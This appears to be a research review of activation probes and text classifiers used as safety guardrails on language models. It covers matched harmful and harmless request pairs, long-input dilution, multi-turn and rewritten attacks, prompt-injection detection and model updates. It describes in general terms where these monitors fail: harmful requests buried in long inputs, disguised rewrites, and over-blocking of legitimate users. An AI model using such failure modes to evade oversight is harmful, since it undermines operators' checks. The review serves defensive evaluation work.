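A nurse may ask how much of a sedative would stop a patient's breathing, and someone planning a poisoning needs the same fact. Security and legal work overlap with misuse in a similar way. A probe that detects the subject rather than the harm would flag a large share of what hospital staff type, so the guardrail would block requests from the people the service is meant to help.

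Supporters of probes expect them to learn to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones if the training data includes enough hard negatives, meaning legitimate requests on the same subject. Sceptics suspect that a high score comes from the subject or the phrasing that goes with it. Results on general traffic, such as Anthropic's low refusal rate, can't settle this because most ordinary users never mention nerve agents or malware.

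### A test with matched pairs

Schwarz tested probes on matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share a topic and have a similar form but ask for different actions. For example, one request might concern analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and the other adapting it for unauthorised use. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed every candidate and kept 450 in four separate collections. A request counted as harmful only if it asked for something that would materially help to cause harm, regardless of its vocabulary.

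The main probes were differences of means, one for each of five open models. Schwarz fitted them to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and used another 100 of each to choose the layer and threshold. The broad test used the remaining 320 AdvBench requests and the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Schwarz used the same probes and thresholds for the matched pairs. The table gives the results on the main collection of 70 pairs.

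| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs ordered correctly | Harmful detected | Harmless blocked | Balanced error, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 99% | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 99% | 99% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 81% | 0.23 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97% | 0.29 |
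| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 69% | 0.23 |

Balanced error is the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, so a guardrail that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. At its original threshold, the Llama probe scored 0.49. For the last column, Schwarz repeatedly chose a new threshold on some of the matched pairs and tested it on the others. This lowered every probe's balanced error, but even the best probes still scored 0.23.

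The other three collections gave similar results at the original thresholds, with detection rates of 84% to 100% and false-positive rates of 47% to 100%.

### Why correct ordering doesn't give a usable threshold

The probes made these poor decisions even though they scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. An invented example with three pairs shows how this can happen.

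| Subject | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
| Sedatives | 6 | 4 |
| Tax | 3 | 1 |

This probe orders every pair correctly. But a guardrail applies one threshold to all requests:

| Threshold | Harmful detected | Harmless blocked | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.33 |

No other threshold does better. The AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67, because it compares each harmful request with all three harmless ones, not only with its partner. In this example, a harmful action adds 2 points to the score, while a change of subject can move it by 6. Subtracting the score of a harmless request on the same subject would sort the requests perfectly, but real requests don't come with a harmless partner.

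A narrow service may have an easier problem than a general one, since a company that handles only malware could set its threshold at 8 and make no mistakes. But Schwarz's main collection has only seven pairs in each of its ten categories, too few to check whether a separate threshold for each category would work.

### How general is the failure?

Schwarz uses the term "Entanglement Wall" for a pattern in which a probe does very well on broad data but ranks matched requests much worse, makes poor decisions at the old threshold and still makes many errors at a new one. Schwarz set numerical criteria for this pattern in advance, and only three of the five probes met them all. The confidence intervals for balanced error extended as low as 0.17 for both Qwen probes, below the required 0.20, and the larger Qwen model's drop in AUROC was also too uncertain to meet the criteria. Both probes still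 blocked most of the harmless requests, so missing the criteria doesn't show that they work well.

None of Schwarz's five probes flagged more than 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words, so the probes evidently don't react to every such word. Wang and colleagues' probes did far worse on XSTest, so results on this benchmark depend heavily on how the probe is built. A deployer who checked for false alarms only with XSTest would have approved all five of Schwarz's probes.

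Lexical baselines trained on the same 200 requests dropped further, from an AUROC of about 0.98 on the broad test to between 0.54 and 0.57 on the matched pairs. The activation probe therefore generalized better than classifiers based on words, and much of the problem probably comes from the contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca.

The kind of error also depended on the classifier. Schwarz trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on the same activations, again setting each threshold to catch about 95% of AdvBench-style requests. On the matched pairs, these classifiers blocked at most 21% of harmless requests but detected only 20% to 67% of harmful ones. With new thresholds, logistic regression had a balanced error below 0.20 on four of the five models. The near-total blocking in the first table is specific to the difference of means with a threshold set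 from harmful examples alone.

Two hundred training requests is also very few compared with the tens of thousands used to train Anthropic's biology probes. Schwarz's study is good evidence that a probe trained on a small public dataset can fail badly in specialised work, but we can infer much less from it about a probe that a developer built for that work.

Two of the models were community versions with altered refusal behaviour, but this probably doesn't explain the results, because the unmodified models had the same problem. The labels are a bigger concern, since Schwarz was the only human reviewer of synthetic requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model used as a second judge, agreed with 94% of the labels on individual requests, and removing the disputed pairs changed no AUROC by more than 0.023. But it rated the two requests in a pair as similar in form in only 72% of its judgements. Some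 pairs therefore differ in more than the requested action, which makes the results of training on them harder to interpret.

### Training on matched examples

When Schwarz trained ordinary classifiers on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest, AUROC rose to between 0.98 and 0.995 and balanced error fell to between 0.04 and 0.11 across all three models tested. The classifiers also ranked requests in two of the other collections well, with AUROCs from 0.93 to 0.98. The activations therefore contain information that the broadly trained probes didn't use.

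Some of that information may be an artefact of how the pairs were written. A word-based classifier trained on matched pairs reached 0.955, so the drafting models or the reviewer apparently left clues in the wording. Asking the language model directly gives better evidence that it can tell the requests apart. Qwen 2.5 32B picked the more harmful request in 144 of 151 pairs, regardless of the order in which they were shown, while its broadly trained probe ordered 132 correctly. The model's task was easier because it saw both requests at once.

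Matched pairs may not be the only way to get at the distinction. Schwarz also fitted probes to about 3,000 reviewed requests in 43 categories, using a whitened difference of means:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}\right).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary among requests with the same label. If harmless requests vary widely along some direction, as they might when their subjects differ, that direction gets less weight. In the example with three pairs, this would shrink the 6-point effect of the subject relative to the 2-point effect of the action.

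| Test data for the whitened probes | Harmful detected | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Requests used to set the threshold | 95% | 0.2% |
| Main collection of 70 pairs | 94–97% | 16–26% |
| Other three collections | 81–91% | 5–14% |

The whitened probes did far better than the original probes, even though their training data contained no matched pairs. Blocking 5% to 26% of legitimate work would still be unacceptable in most services, though it might be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade. Schwarz chose this method after seeing that it ranked the matched pairs well, so the results may overstate its accuracy. The training data, prompt format and pooling also changed, so we can't attribute the improvement to whitening alone.

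Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, isolated the effect of the training data more cleanly. Their probes detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in text an agent reads. Researchers usually train these probes only on attacked conversations and take the harmless examples from moments when the agent isn't reading planted text. On such data, a classifier that used seven numbers about the conversation's position and length, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

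For each attack, Kale and Vishwanath made a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the planted text. They also made look-alikes, which have an attack's formatting but a harmless message. They then trained the same kind of classifier with and without these examples. The table gives medians over six open models at a threshold of 0.5.

| Training data | Applications | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Unformatted attacks detected |
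|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | seen in training | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| With matched examples | seen in training | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| Standard | new | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| With matched examples | new | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In familiar applications, training on matched examples removed most false alarms while barely reducing detection. The results on harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, are especially informative because no probe had trained on any. In new applications, false alarms stayed low but the probe missed many more attacks. Its scores were lower there overall, but it still ranked attacks above their clean counterparts fairly well (an AUROC of 0.85), so a lower threshold might recover some of the detection.

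The reduction in false alarms depended heavily on the type of matched example added. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left false alarms on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes to 12%. A developer in medicine or security would therefore have to know which irrelevant differences to cover, and won't find them all in an attack dataset built by someone else.

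### Tests in medicine, biology and chemistry

In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), Broyde and Joshi built 1,800 medical pairs in which a harmful request and a legitimate one concern the same condition. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the output of a 335-million-parameter text encoder. This resembles a probe, but the classifier's inputs come from a separate small model instead of the guarded one. At a 5% false-positive rate, the classifier detected 79% of harmful requests.

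They then made a second set of pairs in which neither request could contain revealing words, such as negations, "fake", "bypass" or the reassuring "safely". Detection of harmful requests fell to 53%, even though the classifier was trained on pairs of this kind. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google language model that judged the requests directly, was still 89% accurate on this set. Given its 2.7% false-positive rate, it detected about 82% of the harmful requests. So matching the subject doesn't remove every shortcut, and a small encoder's output may not contain enough information for a linear classifier to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. Retraining the whole encoder on the first set raised its accuracy on that set from 88% to 93%, close to the language model's 94%. These pairs were synthetic, and clinicians didn't review them all.

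Some guardrails can distinguish harmful medical queries from benign clinical ones. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two text classifiers, and both blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries. Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of benign clinical queries, about five times ShieldGemma's 1.3%. A clinic that compared only their detection rates would miss this difference.

For biological and chemical weapons, He, Sel and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, doubt that better training examples are enough. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, they note that Anthropic's earlier probes still raised false alarms on expert text despite substantial harmless training data from the field. They partly blame training rules that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their method smooths the scores over 16 tokens, as Anthropic's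 probe does, and then averages the eight highest smoothed scores. It also penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised detection by about 36% compared with strong earlier probes that also score text as it appears. The gain suggests that the scoring rule matters as well as the examples. The reason for the gain is less certain, because neighbouring 16-token windows overlap and the eight highest-scoring windows can all include the same alarming term. He et al. chose the threshold that gave 1% false positives on the test's own harmless examples, so an operator who has to set the threshold beforehand may not get the same rates.

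### Authorisation and other missing information

Better examples can teach a probe to distinguish analysing malware from deploying it, because the request states the action. They can't teach it whether the person asking has permission. Schwarz writes the correct label as

$$H = h(T, I, C),$$

where $T$ is the text, $I$ is the user's intent and $C$ is the context, including the user's role and authorisation. A probe has access to $T$ and to whatever the text reveals about the other two.

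Suppose 100 people send the same request for a program that tests a company's login page for weak passwords. Ninety work for the company and ten don't. Identical inputs produce identical activations, so the probe gives all 100 the same score. The guardrail can refuse 90 legitimate users or help ten intruders, and no training set will change that. In general, if $q(x)$ is the share of people sending text $x$ whose request is harmful, the lowest possible error rate for any classifier that sees only the text is

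$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(q(x),\,1-q(x)\big)\big].$$

For the login request, the minimum is 10%. The same limit applies to a large language model judge and a human reviewer who sees only the text.

Schwarz labelled each request in the matched pairs by the action it asked for, and counted authorisation only when the request mentioned it. The text therefore contained the information needed to label it correctly. This means missing authorisation doesn't explain the errors on these pairs, and better training can reduce them. But a probe trained on such labels may learn to lower its score when a request claims authorisation, even though anyone can type such a claim.

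Operators can often check whether a user has a legitimate role or authorization that the text of a request can't prove. A hospital knows which accounts belong to pharmacists, and a security company knows which systems a client has hired it to test. Schwarz suggests using authenticated evidence like this directly in the decision, along with rate limits and human review. An operator could instead add the verified role to the model's instructions, but the compliance results give little reason to expect the probe to pick it up. Sadhu and colleagues tested pairs in which the conversation was identical and only the written policy determined whether it was acceptable, and their probe had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

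### An experiment that would settle the question

A useful experiment would keep the language model, the classifier and the number of training examples fixed and vary only the harmless examples. One probe would train on ordinary requests, another on unpaired requests from practitioners in the field, and a third on matched pairs. Other practitioners would write the test pairs, so that one author's habits couldn't inflate the probes' scores. Separate legitimate traffic would be used to set the threshold, allowing at most perhaps 1% false alarms. A lexical baseline and a language-model judge would receive the same text as the guarded model.

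Two experts would independently label every test request, with "it depends on who is asking" as an allowed answer. None of the studies above combines these features. Schwarz's classifiers trained on matched pairs come closest, but they were transferred only between collections with the same reviewer, and the published transfer results cover how they rank requests but not their thresholds.

If the probe trained on matched pairs kept a high detection rate within the false-alarm limit, supporters would be right that the failures come mainly from poor training data. If it failed while the language-model judge succeeded on the same requests, the problem would be in the probe or the activations it uses. If the experts often said that the answer depends on who is asking, the operator would need to verify users' roles before any classifier of requests could work well.

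## Does a probe trained on short prompts work on long documents and conversations?

A probe that distinguishes harmful from legitimate requests in short prompts may fail when the same request appears inside a long document. Most published probes are trained on texts of a few sentences, but users paste in whole code repositories, and software agents read emails and web pages. Much of the difficulty comes from how the probe combines its token scores.

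Suppose a user puts a harmful request of 100 tokens into a code repository, and the whole input has 900,000 tokens. The probe gives each harmful token a logit of 5 and every other token a logit of −1. The mean is

$$\frac{100 \times 5 - 899{,}900 \times 1}{900{,}000} \approx -0.9993.$$

An equally long repository without the request has a mean score of −1, so no practical threshold can separate the two. With these scores, the mean rises above zero only if harmful tokens make up more than a sixth of the text.

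Taking the maximum finds the request easily, because the highest logit is 5 however long the text is. But a longer text gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the probe scores a short window of tokens at each position, and a harmless window's score has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold. If the windows are independent, a harmless text of $n$ windows has a $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$ chance of raising at least one false alarm, as with repeated checks on an agent.

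| Windows in the text | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 900,000 | 59% |

Neighbouring windows overlap and code repeats itself, so the real rate for long texts would probably be lower. Still, a threshold that looks strict on short prompts can be useless on long ones. To keep the false alarm rate at 0.1% for a text of 900,000 windows, the operator has to make a false alarm in each window 900 times less likely. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, this means raising the threshold from about 4.8 to 6.0 standard deviations above their mean. If extreme scores are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the threshold has to rise further, and the probe will miss more attacks.

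### A test with inputs of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues encountered both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes used activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers deliberately left long inputs out of both the training data and the validation data used to choose thresholds.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
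|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Short hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks and hard negatives | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks and long ordinary prompts | no | no | yes |
| Disguised attacks | no | no | yes |

No prompt appears in more than one column. For ordinary prompts, the researchers used only non-coding prompts in validation and only coding prompts in the test. Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the short hard negatives, which include requests to check code for vulnerabilities and questions from students on security-training platforms.

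To make long inputs, the researchers added related public repositories to short coding requests until the prompt almost reached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. For long attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository, so the test didn't cover harmful content spread through the code. The long harmless inputs were ordinary programming, so the test also doesn't show how often a probe would flag a security company's long but legitimate documents.

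The researchers compared classifiers by the same weighted error that they minimised to set thresholds. With $o$, $m$ and $h$ the average error rates on ordinary traffic, attacks and hard negatives, their published test errors match

$$E = \frac{50\,o + 5\,m + 2\,h}{57}.$$

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to classify the test inputs directly, had averages of about 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives an error of 2.04%. (The formula printed in the paper applies the weights to each dataset separately, without averaging within each kind first. That would give Flash an error of about 3.1%, still lower than that of any probe.)

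### Attention, maxima and rolling windows

The researchers compared simple linear probes with several more elaborate ones. The latter first pass each token's activation through a small neural network, which produces a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. An attention probe then learns two vectors. The value vector $v$ scores a token, and the query vector $q$ determines how much that token counts:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q^\top y_j}}.$$

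Their probes usually have ten such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up the results. An attention probe can update a running average for each head as tokens arrive, so it doesn't need to store earlier tokens.

The weighting helps the probe find a harmful passage, but it helps less as the text gets longer. Suppose each of the 100 harmful tokens has a query score $q^\top y_j$ of 6 and a value score of 5, while every other token has a query score of 0 and a value score of −1. Each harmful token then counts about 400 times as much as an ordinary one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the harmful passage gets 98% of the weight and the probe's output is 4.9. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same passage gets only 4% of the weight because there are so many ordinary tokens, and the output is −0.7.

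The second design, MultiMax, removes the averaging and takes the highest value score for each of the $H$ heads:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_j\, v_k^\top y_j.$$

Adding text after a passage can never lower this score, so harmless tokens can't dilute the passage's effect. For the same reason, harmless texts tend to score higher as they get longer.

The third design averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. For one head,

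$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}\, v^\top y_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q^\top y_j}}, \qquad f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \bar v_t.$$

In the example above, a window inside the harmful passage scores 5 however long the text is. Averaging over ten tokens also makes a single odd token less likely to trigger an alarm, much as in Anthropic's smoothed probe.

### Results on long inputs

The table shows how each classifier performed at the threshold chosen on short prompts. The last two rows are Gemini models that the researchers prompted to give a verdict, so they have no threshold.

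| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
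| Rolling window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

A developer who tested only short prompts would have seen little difference between the probes. The mean-pooled linear probe and the attention probe missed nearly all harmful long inputs, as expected if the extra text dilutes the signal. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but their own attention probe flagged none of the harmless ones. MultiMax with 20 heads flagged too many harmless long inputs and would have stopped most ordinary programmers who pasted in a large codebase. A higher threshold for long inputs might have helped, but the researchers report only thresholds set on short prompts.

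The rolling-window probe solved most of the problem without training on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further experiments after seeing the test results, so its measured performance may be slightly too favorable. The percentages are consistent with the probe missing 7 of 231 long attacks in the test set, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6% for the true miss rate on attacks of this kind.

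The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This selection typically reduced test error by only 0.3 percentage points, while the test errors of a typical version of the best design and a typical mean-pooled linear probe differed by 3.9 points.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at ones that also rely on maxima. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long ordinary prompts. AlphaEvolve used some long inputs to decide which designs to keep, so this isn't quite a test of generalisation from short to long inputs.

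Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well as changing its design, so the original probe failed because it hadn't been trained on long inputs. However, this training cost 22 times as much, since the activations for million-token inputs don't fit in processor memory and have to be loaded in pieces. The problem would be much smaller for a deployer whose documents have 5,000 tokens, and training directly on such documents may well be the simplest solution.

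The rolling window also seems to have no advantage when training and test data are alike. On public classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, and the rolling-window version had 0.979. The benefit of the rolling window is that developers don't have to collect and process long training examples.

### Did the probes outperform Gemini?

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes, a rolling-window probe that uses MultiMax's rule at test time, outperforms all the language models. Their results contradict this, since Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have a lower test error. In the appendix, they also report results after weighting missed attacks by 1 instead of 5 and choosing the probes' thresholds again.

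| Classifier | Test error, misses weighted 5 | Test error, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Rolling window, MultiMax rule at test time | 2.50% | 0.95% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 2.64% | 0.88% |

The selected probe comes out ahead in the last column, but the probe named in the claim still doesn't. Which classifier looks best depends on how much weight is given to missed attacks. The probes also have an advantage when that weight changes, because an operator can move their thresholds, whereas the prompted models' classifications are the same in both columns. At the new threshold, the selected probe flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%.

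The results do support the researchers' more modest claim that the best probes perform comparably to Flash and Pro at a small fraction of the cost, which they estimate at less than a ten-thousandth. Several probes also had a lower error than Flash-Lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini models. Flash-Lite had an error of 3.71% and missed more than half of the long attacks.

A cascade that combines a probe with Flash may be better still. It had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The researchers drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best points look better than they would on new data. They also warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap.

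The intervals are hard to compare because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Those for probes reflect only the variation between random starting points, while those for language models reflect only the limited number of test examples. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a cascade can roughly match Flash for far less money, but only weak evidence that it makes fewer errors.

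### Conversations and disguised requests

The new designs handled long inputs better than any other part of the problem. The multi-turn attacks start with harmless or ambiguous questions about security and gradually become malicious. The hard negatives follow a similar course but stay legitimate.

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 63% | 8% |
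| Linear, moving average | 5% | 75% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 26% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 20% |

The first two rows come from the same kind of linear probe with different pooling rules. The moving average, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced partly to handle long texts, missed very few attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations, so it had mostly exchanged missed attacks for false alarms. The rolling-window probe did better overall but still missed a quarter of the attacks.

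One reason may be that such a conversation can be harmful even if no ten-token window in it looks harmful. A window's activations can carry information about earlier turns, but the probe has to learn to use it, and the published breakdown of the training set lists only 41 multi-turn attacks. The test is also small, with about 61 harmless conversations, judging by the percentages. Training on more conversations is an obvious step to try before concluding that probes can't detect multi-turn attacks.

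In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests to make them harder to recognise. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the guardrail. The findings still contributed to the probes Google now runs on Gemini, which suggests that Google considers probes useful as one safeguard among several.

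### When the activations change with length

Better pooling relies on a harmful passage producing much the same activations in a long text as in a short one. This may not hold, because an attention layer computes weighted averages over earlier tokens, and an average over more tokens varies less. If a layer spread its attention evenly over $N$ independent tokens, the standard deviation of its output would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Going from 256 to 4,096 tokens would reduce it to a quarter of its original value.

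*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, the outputs of the first attention layer vary less between texts as the texts get longer. This happens even though attention in a real model is uneven and neighbouring words depend on each other. A probe trained on short texts has weights and a threshold fitted to the spread of activations in those texts, and that spread may be different in long ones.

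*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested an activation guardrail that is especially vulnerable to such changes. kNNGuard involves no training. It stores the last-token activations of 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, finds the 13 most similar to a new prompt at each of nine layers, and scores the prompt by how many of these are forbidden, with closer matches counting more. The stored examples had at most 256 tokens. The table shows kNNGuard's AUROC for detecting harmful content and for detecting answers that a source document doesn't support.

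| Task | Model | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Harmful content | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |
| Unsupported answers | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.995 | 0.725 | 0.598 |
| Unsupported answers | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.992 | 0.695 | 0.513 |

On texts of more than 1,000 tokens, the ranking is close to chance. The longest of these texts had about 6,500 tokens, so a guardrail can fail on inputs far shorter than a million tokens.

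For harmful content, dilution of a short passage can't be the main reason. The harmful material ran throughout the long prompts, and a small text encoder detected it about equally well in the first, middle or last 256 tokens. This encoder, the other half of kNNGuard, processed only the beginning of each long prompt but still had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81, outperforming in this test the guardrail that used activations computed from the whole prompt.

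Ronchetti attributes much of the decline to activations that drift as texts get longer, but the results on unsupported answers fit this explanation less well. On Qwen, the average activation of supported answers had a similarity to the stored examples of 0.84 for short texts, 0.18 for medium ones and 0.26 for long ones. If length alone caused the drift, the long texts should have had the lowest similarity. The benchmark combines six datasets, and the stored short examples all came from one, so the medium and long texts probably differed from the stored examples in source as well as length.

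Ronchetti then tried to fix the guardrail by storing longer examples. The table shows the AUROC of the activation method on texts over 1,000 tokens, averaged over the two models.

| Version | Harmful content | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short stored examples | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| Short and long examples together | 0.672 | 0.570 |
| Separate set of long examples | 0.722 | 0.607 |
| Separate long set, scored at every 256th token | 0.828 | 0.562 |

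The last version averages the two highest scores in the text. For harmful content, it raised the AUROC well beyond what chance could explain, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.86. It needed only 100 long examples and no extra passes through the model.

The same step made unsupported answers harder to detect. In those texts the answer comes after the source document, so an activation taken halfway through the document can't contain information about whether the document supports the answer. Taking a maximum or near-maximum over positions helps only if evidence of a violation is available before the end.

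Ronchetti recommends keeping a separate set of long examples by default. On unsupported answers in texts of 257 to 1,000 tokens, the separate set lowered the AUROC from 0.710 to 0.649, while storing short and long examples together raised it to 0.853. The separate set contained only texts of more than 512 tokens, so many of the inputs were shorter than any example in it. A deployer who sorts inputs by length therefore has to check every length band, including those near the boundary. The audit reports only AUROC, so it's unclear how many false alarms any of these versions would raise at a fixed threshold.

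### Text classifiers have the same problem

Text classifiers can also miss harmful content in long documents, so using a separate one for them may not help. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful or harmless texts inside Wikipedia passages and tested 15 text guardrails on inputs from 256 to 32,768 words. Detection of harmful texts fell by about 50 percentage points on average. WildGuard fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%.

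In a second set of inputs, they repeated the harmful text until it filled the whole input. This separated the effect of length from the effect of dilution with harmless filler.

| Input | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text among harmless passages | 76% | 25% |
| Harmful text repeated throughout | 85% | 68% |

Length alone accounts for a drop of 18 points, and the rest comes mainly from dilution. In the six guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined more closely, the share of attention going to the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value. Average detection rose from 48% to 70% when the guardrails could attend only to the harmful text. It fell to 24% when they could attend only to an equal amount of random filler, so shortening the input wasn't enough by itself.

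The simplest remedy is to split the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, classify each one and flag the whole input if any chunk is flagged. Chen and colleagues combined this with a rule that chooses the chunk size by input length. On their own benchmark, the F1 score fell from 85% to 79% between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 83% to 40% without chunks. But this method is another way of taking a maximum, so false alarms become more likely as the number of chunks grows. An input of 32,768 words contains 64 chunks of 512 words, and if each harmless chunk has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, 47% of harmless inputs of that length will be flagged.

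Their main benchmark probably understates this risk because they discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of several guardrails flagged as unsafe. A hospital's records or a security firm's reports would contain many passages that a guardrail flags. Splitting the text also separates a request from context that might make it legitimate or harmful.

### Tool output and other languages

Agents add another change of form, because the text to be checked may come from a tool at any stage of a long task. The classifier that Kale and Vishwanath built from seven numbers about position and length shows how length can become a shortcut. The four position numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86 in the usual test, and the three length measures raised it above 0.9, since planting an attack in a tool's output makes the output longer. Against harmless planted text of similar length, all seven numbers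 together scored only 0.59 to 0.65. (Ronchetti cites this work as evidence that activations drift with length, but its main experiments are about probes using length and position as clues.)

Adding harmless conversations to the training data isn't enough to remove the shortcut. Harmless counterparts taken from the same moments as the attacks cut false alarms from 57% to 22%, but the same number of harmless examples from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. Harmless training conversations should therefore match the harmful ones in length and stage as well as subject.

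Kale and Vishwanath also checked whether thresholds carry over to tools and applications absent from training. They set each threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, from either the training applications or the new one. The table shows the share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) that each classifier caught in new applications.

| Classifier, trained with matched examples | Threshold from training applications | Threshold from the new application |
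|---|---|---|
| Probe | 82% | 74% |
| Text classifier based on word frequencies | 38% | 87% |

The probe's threshold carried over much better than the text classifier's. But when thresholds were set on local traffic, the very simple text classifier caught more attacks than the probe. A deployer who has such traffic should therefore test both. These results come from one simulated benchmark with four applications, and real tool output contains more text that resembles instructions.

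David and Fomin found that adding an instruction improved transfer between datasets of single prompts. They didn't test conversations or tool transcripts, and they describe any extension to these, or to inputs full of tables and code, as a conjecture.

There is less evidence on languages. Chen and colleagues retested six text guardrails after replacing the English Wikipedia passages around the harmful texts with other material. From the shortest inputs to the longest, detection fell from 72% to 39% with Chinese passages, from 84% to 49% with program code and from 69% to 27% with real chat conversations. Dilution therefore isn't limited to English prose. But only the surrounding text changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a guardrail recognises a harmful request written in Chinese. Anthropic's researchers included translated prompts in the training data for their biology probes but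 didn't publish separate results by language. A clinic with patients who write in Polish or Urdu would have to collect harmless and harmful examples in those languages and measure both error rates itself.

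## Does a validated probe stay valid when the model is updated?

A deployer validates a probe on one version of the model, and an update changes the activations while the probe's weights and threshold stay as they were. If a text's activation goes from $h$ to $h+d$, its logit becomes

$$w^\top (h+d)+b = (w^\top h+b) + w^\top d.$$

Only the part of the change that lies along $w$ affects the score. With the weights $(2,-1)$ from the first worked example, an update that adds $(1,2)$ to every activation changes no score, because $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$. A much smaller change of $(0.5,0)$ raises every score by 1. So an operator can't tell from the size of a change in the activations whether the probe still works. In real updates $d$ differs from text to text, which can change the ranking of texts as well as the overall level of their scores.

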